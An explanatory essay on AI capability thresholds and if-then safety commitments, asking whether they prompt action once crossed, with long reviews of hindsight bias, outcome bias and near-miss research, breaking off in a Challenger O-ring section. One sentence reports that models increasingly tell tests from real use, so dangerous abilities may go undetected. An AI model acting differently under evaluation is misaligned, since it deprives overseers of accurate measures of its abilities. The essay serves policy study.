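# Whether AI danger thresholds agreed in advance still prompt action once they are crossed

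## What a danger threshold promises, and the steps between crossing and action

A capability threshold is a described level of AI ability at which someone has committed to respond. Once a model reaches it, the developer may have to add safeguards, hold back a release or stop training. AI companies have published such thresholds since 2023, and governments have since included them in international agreements and laws. At first these commitments required little of anyone, because no model seemed to be near a threshold. That changed in 2025, so it is now possible to examine whether thresholds agreed in advance still prompt action once a model crosses them.

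An if-then commitment is a promise of the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y." Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea, gave an example about chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and even fewer also want to. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would give that expertise to anyone with access to the model. So before such a model exists, the developer promises that if one of its models can do this, it will have certain protections in place, and that it will wait if they are not ready.

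The "if" in this example is an AI's ability to coach a malicious person, interactively, until that person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky gives rough figures in his notes. The person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and "substantial" might mean better than 10 percent. He doesn't specify how much damage counts as catastrophic.

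Someone then has to test whether a model has crossed the threshold. The ideal experiment would give novices the model and ask them to build the weapon, but nobody can run it. Researchers can instead set harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the hard steps, or study how a human expert advises novices over chat and turn the transcripts into test questions. Mostly they use quizzes, which are much easier than the real task. A model that does badly on a quiz is probably far from the threshold, but a good score is only weak evidence that it has crossed. Developers can allow for this with a buffer, acting when tests suggest that the threshold is near, before there is proof that the model has passed it.

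The developer may then deploy the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from extracting the advice, and may store it only where terrorists are very unlikely to steal the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

The least settled part of the example is who makes sure all this happens. The company itself runs the test, reads the result and installs the protections. Karnofsky pointed to policies that involve the board or outside auditors, but did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. He argued that regulators would have to enforce such promises in the long run.

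### Where the thresholds come from

Chris Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, dates the idea of if-then commitments to early 2023. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and where Painter directs policy, formulated it with outside advisers. Painter calls the commitments "conditional redlines" and thinks the condition made them acceptable. They give a plan to people who expect dangerous AI soon, while people who think the danger is remote or imaginary lose almost nothing by agreeing, since they believe the condition will never be met. The arrangement is clever, but it causes a problem later, because some of those who agreed did so expecting never to have to act.

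The AI company Anthropic published the first such policy, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels and bound the company to pause training, or delay release, whenever its models advanced faster than the protections for their level. Anthropic's later statement *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish thresholds and, in the extreme, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below them, according to the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) reports that 27 nations also promised at the summit to work on shared thresholds.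 *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that there was still no single accepted set by January 2026.

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains. These companies must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how they define and assess their thresholds, but they still choose where those thresholds lie. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a little more specific about form, calling for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

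METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a published policy in December 2025. Nine of the policies contain capability thresholds, nine contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development. All twelve provide for updates. Outside this group, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no published framework at three Chinese developers, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, in July 2026.

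### Why anyone decides in advance

The case for agreeing on a danger threshold in advance is that developers who wait until a dangerous model arrives will have better information but will also face pressures they do not feel today. By then they will have spent the money, promised the product to customers and watched a rival prepare its own.

The standard illustration of this problem is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens but knew that their song would make him steer for the rocks, so he had his crew tie him to the mast beforehand. The social theorist Jon Elster built a theory of self-binding on the story. *The odyssey of Jon Elster* (O'Leary, 1987) describes the mast as a precaution against predictable weakness of will. In a later chapter, *Ulysses Revisited* (2009), Elster lists what people protect themselves against: passion, a change in their preferences, and time-inconsistency, the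 habit of preferring one thing from a distance and another up close. They can remove an option, make it harder or slower to reach, or keep themselves from knowing about it. Seneca says Julius Caesar used the last method when he found letters to his enemy Pompey from men who seemed to have been neutral or on Pompey's side. Caesar burned the letters so that their contents would not anger him.

AI companies have mostly used the middle method. Publishing a threshold makes it embarrassing to go back on. Anthropic's 2023 policy also delayed changes by requiring the board to approve them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and by requiring the company to record them in the public document before acting on them. Anthropic also made a pause easier to carry out by promising in the policy to manage its finances so that it could afford one. None of these measures removes the option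 of backing out, because a company's board can still rewrite the policy.

### From crossing to action

Once a model crosses a threshold, four things have to happen for the promise to protect anyone. Somebody has to measure the crossing, and somebody with authority has to declare it. The developer then has to respond as it promised and keep that response up after attention has moved elsewhere.

Measurement fails when testers do not draw out a model's full abilities, or when the model behaves differently under test. The latter problem has grown. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

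Someone also has to decide whether a test score amounts to a crossing, and that person usually works for the company. The Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. Outsiders have trouble checking the decision because companies often rely on tests they don't share. Thresholds also differ between companies. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, point out that OpenAI defines its "High" level for cyberattacks by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its own by the extra harm to expect. The same model can therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

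A policy can appear to specify what happens after a threshold is crossed but fail to do so. METR counted xAI among the companies with both thresholds and conditions for halting deployment. Seven months later, the Future of Life Institute judged that xAI had no procedure connecting a breach to a deployment decision, which made its thresholds "effectively non-binding". The two findings are compatible because METR recorded what the policies contain, while the institute's reviewers graded how well they work.

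The response also has to be maintained, because new methods of attack may defeat safeguards that held at release, and better tools can reveal abilities that a model's first tests missed. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if a model already on sale turned out to meet the threshold, the company would stop taking new customers for it and check existing uses for serious risk.

Some invented numbers show how quickly a chain like this loses force. Suppose the chance that somebody measures a crossing is 0.8. Suppose that, once measured, the chance of a declaration is 0.7, and that, once declared, the chance of the promised response is 0.6. Then

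0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336

and the developer acts in about a third of all crossings, although every single step is more likely than not to succeed. Out of 100 crossings, testers catch 80, companies declare 56, and about 34 get the response. Anterola and colleagues use the same arithmetic for the stages of a cyberattack. The stages need not be independent of one another. Each figure only has to be the chance of success given that all the earlier steps have succeeded.

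The calculation also shows which improvements would help most. Perfect tests would raise the result from 34 to 42, while raising the last figure from 0.6 to 0.9 would bring it to about 50. If three in ten responses later lapse, the original 34 falls to about 24. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real values. But much of the technical work on thresholds goes into testing, the first factor, which is already the highest in this example.

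Developers can also act before the measurement is conclusive. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models might help people create biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*). A rule that treats doubt as a crossing improves the measuring step but not the later ones. If such a rule caught half of the 20 crossings that testers miss in the example, the number that lead to action would rise only from 34 to 38.

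### Honoured, renegotiated, ignored, or never declared

A developer whose new model reaches Karnofsky's weapons threshold honours it by securing the weights and releasing the model only behind protections that hold against determined users. The developer renegotiates the threshold if it changes the policy so that this model needs weaker protections or none, whether after the crossing or shortly before, when it can see the crossing coming. It ignores the threshold if it releases the model as planned and leaves the policy unchanged.

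A policy revision is a renegotiation if it changes the response to a threshold that a model has reached or is about to reach. Other revisions can be routine. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, and in the first, Anthropic already expected routine updates such as the definition of higher levels. Vague wording can make it hard to judge whether a revision changes the response. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored twelve company frameworks, found many commitments too vague for a reader to tell whether the company had kept them.

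Escape clauses complicate the sorting because a developer can keep its word without putting the promised safeguard in place. Painter recalls that an early proposal for these policies let a developer continue past its own red line if it believed the danger from AI in general was already intolerable and stopping would make things worse. The developer had to notify the authorities, call for the government to intervene, and be open with its staff and the public.

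The remaining case is a crossing that nobody declares. Outsiders cannot tell it from no crossing at all, so it distorts any tally of kept promises, which can count only declared crossings. In the numerical example, companies keep their promise in 34 of the 56 declared crossings, or about 60 percent, but in only 34 percent of all crossings.

### When a change of mind is legitimate

In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) likes to ask graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, the one who ordered them to tie him to the mast or the one shouting to be untied. The answer was fairly easy for the crew, because Ulysses had warned them about his later self. With AI thresholds, the later judgment may well be the wiser one. Karnofsky himself expected that many of the tests and protections of 2024 could look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning. A rule against ever revising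 them would lock in mistakes made by people who had never seen the models being tested.

Whether a developer is justified in moving a threshold after a model crosses it depends on the reason for the change. Suppose a model crosses the threshold on a biology quiz, and a controlled trial then finds that novices with the model do no better at the relevant laboratory work than novices without it. That is new evidence about the danger itself, of a kind the developer could have agreed beforehand to accept. But if the model has been on sale for some months without disaster, and staff now remember having always thought the threshold was too low, they are reasoning from hindsight. A rival's launch date doesn't justify a change either, because it gives no evidence about whether the model can help to build a weapon.

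These motives mix in practice, and a company will naturally present the best of them. An outsider can check the order of events more easily than the motives. Anthropic's 2023 policy required the company to stop training if a model triggered a test before the next level's protections were ready. The company would then analyse whether the test had been "overly conservative". If it had been, the company would build new tests and publish the revised policy before resuming training. Because the pause came first, the company could not use the analysis to avoid it.

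Under the same document, Anthropic would measure a model's danger against a world without other companies' language models, because a rival's dangerous model did not make its own acceptable. It would make an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing toward imminent catastrophe, and even then it would loosen its limits only in consultation with governments. The Seoul text was more permissive. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in AGORA's archived copy, allows the companies' approaches to "evolve" so long as they publish their reasons, and it sets no limits on those reasons. By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, and some of them cited the conduct of competitors.

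## How knowing the outcome changes what people remember predicting

When a model crosses a threshold and no disaster follows, the people deciding whether to keep the threshold have to recall how dangerous the crossing looked beforehand. They are likely to remember it as less dangerous than it looked, because people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how likely it seemed in advance. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) gives the example of a voter who thought in August 2008 that Barack Obama had a 60 percent chance of becoming president. After the election, the voter looks back and puts the August chance at 80 percent or more.

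Learning from an outcome is not a bias. A doctor who sees a tumour on a new X-ray should use it to treat the patient. Roese and Vohs explain that the error is to blame an earlier doctor for missing the tumour when that doctor had only an older, less clear X-ray. Likewise, new evidence that a model is less dangerous than people feared doesn't show that their fear was unreasonable when they set the threshold, or that they were never really afraid.

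### The first experiments

The founding experiment appeared in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). Students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence giving the ending, which was different for each group: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement or a stalemate without one. Everyone then estimated how likely each of the four endings had been, given the facts in the account.

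Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 33.8 percent chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2 percent. False endings also raised estimates. Students who believed the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome a 38.4 percent chance, compared with 21.3 percent among those who did not know the ending. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using four events, which allowed 24 comparisons. In all 24, students who read that an ending had happened rated it more likely than students who did not know. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, and the rise tended to be largest for unlikely endings.

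The endings also changed which facts students considered important. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated the importance of this fact at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11.

The students may have learned something about colonial wars from the ending, which would justify changing their estimates. Fischhoff concedes that a judge who had seen four identical wars, two of them Gurkha victories, could properly raise the odds after hearing of a third Gurkha victory. To find out whether this explained the results, Fischhoff asked another 80 students to answer as they would have done without knowing the ending. Their estimates for the reported ending were still 9.2 points higher on average than those of the uninformed group. In a third experiment,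 94 students had to guess the answers of other students who did not know what had happened, and those who knew an ending put its chance 8.7 points higher than those who didn't. So even if the students had learned something, they could not set it aside when asked to, and they assumed that less informed people had seen it too.

None of these students had made a forecast of their own, so Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, had people make one first. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in the first half of 1972, Israeli students gave a probability to each of 15 possible outcomes of a trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once or the two superpowers agreeing to a joint space programme. Weeks or months later, without warning, the researchers asked the students to recall their probabilities, or to reconstruct any they had forgotten. The students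 then marked which events they believed had happened.

For events they believed had happened, about three quarters of participants mostly remembered giving higher numbers than they really had. The share was 67 percent when they recalled their forecasts after two weeks and 84 percent after three to six months. The bias was much weaker for events they believed had not happened. Only 57 percent mostly remembered giving lower numbers than they had, which is hard to distinguish from chance, and the share was 51 percent after the longer delay.

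This difference matters for AI thresholds because a crossing without harm involves both an event that happened, the model reaching the described ability, and one that didn't, the disaster. If the Nixon results carry over, people will falsely remember expecting the crossing more consistently than they falsely remember never expecting a disaster. A crossing that people remember expecting is less alarming than one they remember as a surprise. Fischhoff and Beyth had not predicted the difference. They suggested that people may hardly notice events that fail to happen. They also pointed out that many observers had expected more from Nixon's trips, so the students may have remembered being surprised by how little came of them.

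Fischhoff and Beyth worried most that misremembering a prediction would lead to a bad decision the next time. Suppose a planner is unprepared for an event they had given a 30 percent chance. They now remember having given it 50 percent, so they resolve to prepare for anything with a 50 percent chance. When another event they consider 30 percent likely happens, they will be unprepared again.

### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

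Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three levels, which are easy to confuse. Memory distortion ("I said it would happen") is about an earlier forecast, so someone can disprove the claim by checking that forecast. Inevitability ("It had to happen") is about the world, and foreseeability ("I knew it would happen") is about the speaker's own insight. Roese and Vohs treat the levels as layers that partly influence one another.

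In three studies of political elections, Blank, Nestler and colleagues (2008, *How many hindsight biases are there?*) found that how far people's memories of their predictions had shifted was essentially unrelated to how foreseeable the result now seemed to them. The two effects sometimes went in opposite directions. A fourth study found a similar split between memory shifts and how inevitable the result seemed. In *Perceiving events as both inevitable and unforeseeable in hindsight*, Blank and Nestler surveyed 101 people online about Leipzig's failed bid to host the Olympic Games. As the title indicates, a person can believe both that a failure was inevitable and that nobody could have foreseen it.

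The effects can go in opposite directions in a single group of people. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' memories of their own expectations moved 7.2 points toward the outcome. But after learning the outcome, they rated it 12.6 points less foreseeable and 8.5 points less inevitable than they had before, so a researcher who measured only foreseeability would have found the opposite of hindsight bias.

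What people have at stake partly determines which effect they show. Roese and Vohs report that people who feel they were in control of something that went badly tend to say they could never have seen it coming, because this excuses them. Bystanders tend to say they knew it would happen, because this flatters them. After an AI disaster, the developer would probably call it unforeseeable and outside critics would probably call it obvious, whatever either had said before. Several of the studies in the review also found more hindsight bias after good outcomes than after bad ones. A developer that released a model past a threshold and saw no harm has had a good outcome, and its staff lose nothing by believing they always knew the release was safe.

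### How large the effect is

Hindsight bias is common but usually modest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more likely, which they called small. They estimated that the bias would change the decisions of 0 to 27 percent of people, depending on how familiar the task was and what people had learned about the outcome. On a board of ten, that would be at most two or three members, which would matter only in a close vote.

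*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 252 results from 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.42. An effect of this size means that the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher chance than about 65 percent of people who don't. The other meta-analysis found a similar effect, since its correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations when the groups are equal in size. Both found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, so the average should be somewhat lower for real events and case histories, which are closer to a dispute about an AI threshold.

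Recent attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists one success and two failures. In the successful replication, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between those who knew the outcome and those who didn't. When they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was 0.12.

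These replications used stories about strangers, in which the readers had no forecast to defend. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* tested people's memory for their own judgements and found an effect near the older average. Before a task, 399 people said how confident they were, and they later tried to remember what they had said. Their memories had moved toward how well they actually did, by 0.36 standard deviations. An effect of this size would seldom turn a firm supporter of a threshold into an opponent. It could matter more in a company where many people misremember in the same direction, because their errors would not average out in discussion.

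### How people rebuild a forgotten forecast

According to Hoffrage, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Hindsight Bias: A By-product of Knowledge Updating*, most people forget the number they predicted and work it out again from what they know, which has changed in the meantime. The researchers call their model RAFT, for "reconstruction after feedback with take the best". Take the best is a rule for choosing between two options. A person goes through the available clues, starting with the most reliable, until one favours one option over the other, then chooses that option.

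In an invented example, a tester must say which of two AI models, A or B, would be more useful to someone making a biological weapon. She thinks a test of laboratory troubleshooting picks the right model 80 percent of the time, and the amount of computing used in training does so 70 percent of the time. She would rely on the laboratory test first, but she doesn't know how model B did on it. She therefore turns to computing, which favours A, and answers "A" with 70 percent confidence.

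Some months later she learns that B was the more dangerous model. She therefore assumes that B must have done well in the laboratory test, which fills the gap in her knowledge. When a colleague asks what she originally predicted, she can't remember, so she goes through the clues again in the same order. This time the first clue points to B, and she sincerely reports having chosen B with 80 percent confidence.

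In the researchers' own studies, feedback changed what people believed about the clues, and RAFT accounted for 75 percent of the cases in which memories moved toward or away from the outcome. Helping people recall what they had known at the time reduced the bias. This suggests that it would be useful to record the evidence behind a forecast as well as the forecast itself.

The model also implies that information about other cases could change a memory. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, a replication study published in 2025, describes a 2023 experiment by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur in which people's memories of their estimates shifted after they learned the true values of other items in the same domain. Their estimates for new items also improved. A safety team might therefore misremember its forecast for one AI model after a year of working with others, even if it has learned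 nothing new about the first. The same learning would make the team better at judging the next AI model, so preventing it would not be a practical way to stop the bias.

### Measuring a shift in memory

Researchers often express the change in a remembered answer as a share of the distance to the truth. *Memory load of information encoded amplifies the magnitude of hindsight bias* takes the formula from a 1988 paper by Hell and colleagues:

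shift = (original answer − recalled answer) / (original answer − correct answer)

For a forecast, the "correct answer" is 100 percent if the event happened and 0 percent if it didn't. Suppose someone gave a 40 percent chance of serious harm within a year of a crossing. No harm came, and the person now recalls having said 25 percent. Then

(40 − 25) / (40 − 0) = 0.375

and the memory has moved three eighths of the way from the forecast to the outcome. A perfect memory scores 0, and a negative score means that the memory moved away from the outcome. If harm had come and the person recalled 55 percent, the shift would be (40 − 55) / (40 − 100) = 0.25. The memory is again wrong by 15 points, but it had further to go.

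A 15-point shift can change a decision. If the company had agreed that any chance of harm above 30 percent justified the promised safeguards, the remembered forecast would not meet that threshold even though the original did.

Is 0.375 realistic? The Nixon study gives a rough idea. For events that students believed had not happened, Fischhoff and Beyth fitted a line to the typical recalled forecast:

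recalled = 7 + 0.63 × original

A forecast of 40 percent would be remembered as about 32 percent, a shift of 0.195, or roughly half the shift in the example. A forecast of 60 percent would be remembered as about 45 percent. But low forecasts have little room to fall. The line predicts no change at about 19 percent, and a forecast of 10 percent would be remembered as slightly higher, at about 13 percent.

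After a quiet year, therefore, the people who had made high forecasts would remember them as lower than they were. These are the people who were most worried, and who probably argued hardest for the threshold. People who thought the danger remote would remember their forecasts more or less correctly. The line describes students' guesses about a state visit, so its figures may not apply to AI, but a low probability has little room to fall, whatever the subject.

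### Experts and juries

The evidence is mixed on whether expertise reduces hindsight bias. It could help because experts may remember their original judgements better, and because better forecasts leave less room for error. Roese and Vohs note that the 1991 meta-analysis linked expertise to a smaller bias, while the 2004 one, with more studies and a stricter definition of an expert, found no link.

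The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political forecasts from experts over about two decades and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). When asked later what they had predicted, the experts tended to say they had given what happened a higher probability than they really had. This tendency was stronger among those who explained the world through one big idea than among those who drew on many. Tetlock's experts are more like the staff of an AI company than Fischhoff's students are, because forecasting was part of their work and their reputations depended on it.

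Hindsight also affects judgements about which precautions were worth taking. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) used a simplified version of a real lawsuit over a bridge on the Buffalo River. One group watched a slide show about whether the city should pay for staff to tend the bridge in the coming winter, in case of a flood. A second group heard the same expert testimony in a trial set after ice had destroyed the bridge, and decided whether the city should have hired the staff. A third group also saw the trial, but a judge warned them at the end how hard it is to estimate the chance of an event that has already happened (Stetson University, *When A Jury Easily Predicts the Past*, 2023).

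According to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023), 24 percent of the first group wanted the city to pay for the precaution. Those who judged after the accident gave higher estimates of the chance of a flood, and 56.9 percent of them said the city should have paid. The judge's warning made no significant difference.

The disaster made people stricter in this experiment. Given the same testimony, about three quarters of those who judged the city's decision beforehand found it acceptable, while most of those who judged it afterwards found it negligent. The experiment included no group that judged the city after a winter without a flood, which would be a closer parallel to an AI threshold crossed without harm. In that case, people would presumably be more lenient, partly because of outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out.

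### Whether a written record helps

Telling people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it. Fischhoff's students could not ignore the outcome when he asked them to, and the judge's warning failed. In the study with 399 participants, training people to judge their own abilities more accurately did not help either. Guilbault and colleagues found that hindsight bias was as large in studies that tried to reduce it as in studies that did not.

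One method has done better. Arkes and colleagues (1988) gave clinicians a patient's symptoms, several competing diagnoses and the one that had proved correct. Some of the clinicians also had to give a reason why each diagnosis might have been true. Roese and Vohs report that this reduced the bias without removing it. They consider the method consistently effective, which is hard to reconcile with the result from Guilbault and colleagues, unless the average in that meta-analysis combines one effective method with several ineffective ones. People who have to think of ten ways things could have gone differently find it difficult, take this as a sign that no other outcome was plausible, and end up more biased, so Roese and Vohs recommend asking for two or three.

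It may also help to end a review by returning to what people knew beforehand. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants judged events both with hindsight and as if they did not know the outcome, in different orders. Two weeks later, everyone tried again to judge as if they did not know. Those who had ended the first session with hindsight gave the true outcome an average probability of 63 percent, compared with 54 percent for those who had ended it by setting hindsight aside. People seem to have retained the version they rehearsed last.

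The obvious remedy is to write the forecast down, because making one is not enough. Fischhoff and Beyth also questioned students who had made no forecast before Nixon's trips and had to reconstruct what they would have said. They showed much the same bias as students who had made numerical forecasts but could not look them up. A dated record removes the need to remember the forecast, so it fully corrects false claims of "I said it would happen", provided that someone reads it.

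It is less clear that a record changes how people interpret what they wrote. The nearest test comes from science, where many researchers now preregister their studies by publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect the data. Supporters expected this to protect researchers from hindsight bias. Blank, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?*, asked 351 people presenting posters at conferences how expected their results now seemed. Those who had preregistered gave much the same answers as those who had not (a correlation of −0.01). The participants had chosen for themselves whether to preregister, so other differences between the two groups could have hidden a benefit. There may also have been little bias to remove. Blank, Kieslich and colleagues conclude, in a passage quoted in Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight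 Bias*, that psychologists had overestimated how general hindsight bias is.

Even if preregistration doesn't change researchers' impressions, it might still restrain what they report, but the evidence is mixed. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered, and did not find fewer positive results or smaller effects in the preregistered group. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, found a large difference in parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic powers, where 16 percent of results were significant in preregistered studies and 46.6 percent in others. Researchers were not randomly assigned to preregister in either comparison.

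Medicine has used such records for longer, since researchers register clinical trials in advance and state which outcomes they will measure. In the COMPare project, Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against those statements. In 58 of them, the published report left out promised outcomes or added new ones without saying so, to a degree that the team thought needed correcting. The team wrote to the journals about all 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The team could find the changes because the registers had preserved the original promises, but the registers did not stop researchers from making the changes or ensure that journals would acknowledge them.

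Tetlock's experts show how someone can accept the record of a failed forecast without conceding that their judgment was wrong. Experts whose forecasts had failed often argued that they had only been wrong about the timing, or that the predicted event had almost happened. Some said they had made the right mistake, because overestimating a danger was better than underestimating it. Each of these defences can be correct. A warning about AI may well be early, and an unnecessary safeguard may well do less harm than a missing one. But when an expert makes such an argument only after the forecast has failed, other people cannot tell whether it is a good reason or an excuse.

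None of these studies tested AI thresholds, so applying them to AI companies is an inference. A threshold's wording is fairly safe from faulty memory, because anyone can check what Anthropic promised in 2023 in METR's collection of old policy versions. Its interpretation is more vulnerable, because a threshold specifies which ability calls for which response but often omits how likely its authors thought the harm was and what evidence they had. Karnofsky's figure of 10 percent for a "substantial" chance, for instance, appears in his notes but not in the threshold. Without those notes, a company that has gone a year without an attack could sincerely read "substantial" as 50 percent, and the threshold's text would not rule that out.

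## Why a line crossed without harm comes to look too strict

Usually, after a threshold is crossed, the model has the ability people feared, customers are using it, and no catastrophe has followed. Releasing the model then looks like a good decision, and a threshold that would have prevented the release looks like a mistake. Hindsight bias may explain some of this, since people misremember how dangerous the crossing seemed. But someone who remembers the original forecast accurately can still show outcome bias by judging the decision by its result.

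Baron and Hershey's *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988) separated the two biases by telling people the odds. Twenty students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor went ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 percent of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Every student saw both versions, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it. Across all matched cases, students rated the success higher 44 percent of the time and the failure higher 9 percent of the time. When the last eight students were asked whether the outcome should count, seven said it should not, but those seven still showed the bias.

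Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death. The difference was 1.10 standard deviations when the doctor had decided and 0.77 when the patient had, which is two to three times the average effect in studies of hindsight bias. But this was a single scenario. Neither experiment included people who didn't learn the outcome, so a death may lower the ratings a lot while a success barely raises them. If so, outcome bias would matter less for thresholds crossed without harm than these figures suggest.

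Baron and Hershey also looked at risks that people had declined. In another experiment, a man chose between $200 for certain and an 80 percent chance of $300, and students rated his choice on a scale from −30 to 30. When he took the $200, they rated the choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost, but only 9.3 if it would have won. An AI company that holds back a model while a rival releases a similar one without incident is in much the same position, because its caution looks worse once the rival's risk has turned out well.

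People also give more authority to decision makers who have been lucky. In the last experiment, students imagined that a classmate was choosing decks of cards for both of them, with a red card winning each of them $20. The classmate drew first from a deck of unknown make-up and then switched to an ordinary one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that the unknown deck is a bad one, but makes less sense after a red card. Yet when the classmate won both times, 13 students became more willing to let them choose again and one became less willing. When the classmate lost both times, three became more willing and 12 less, even though the classmate had a good reason to switch. A board could make the same mistake about executives who released a model past a threshold and were lucky. The experiments did not test how people judge their own decisions, although Baron and Hershey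 thought the bias probably extends to those too.

### Near misses that look like successes

A year without a catastrophe may still contain near misses. A model's safeguards might fail to stop a user from getting weapons advice, but nobody is hurt because the user's attempt fails for an unrelated reason, such as a spoiled ingredient.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested how people judge managers after a near miss. Participants, including NASA employees and contractors, read about a project manager who had made questionable decisions on an uncrewed space mission. In different versions, the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated both differently from the manager whose mission failed.

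In a second set of studies, by Dillon and Tinsley, participants ran a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to risk damaging its wheels. Everyone saw the failure data, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. A written forecast may therefore not keep a threshold in force, because a safety team could leave its official risk estimate unchanged and still behave as though the risk had fallen.

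How people describe a near miss affects how they respond to it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) tested this in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, using scenarios about hurricanes and deep-water drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. Personal experience may push people toward the second view. In *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a survey of agricultural students in Ireland, the 106 who had had a close call in the past year reported higher perceived risk. They had presumably seen for themselves what nearly happened, an experience that staff don't get from reading about a blocked attack in a weekly summary.

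Safety specialists are unusual in treating near misses as warnings before anyone has been hurt, according to *Interpreting Near Misses* from AIHA, an association of workplace health professionals. Most other people see them as false alarms. Leaders can partly change this. A study of uncrewed NASA missions from 1989 to 2010, described in Design World, found that staff recognised more near misses when leaders emphasised safety over goals such as efficiency.

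### How NASA came to accept damaged O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger accident shows how a limit can move a little at a time. The shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. The design allowed for no damage to these rings. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for President Reagan in 1986, traced how NASA came to accept such damage.

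On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned away 0.053 inches of one ring, about a fifth of its thickness. The flight succeeded and launches continued. In December 1982 NASA recognised that the second ring in a joint might not seal if the first failed, and a few months later it waived its requirement for a backup.

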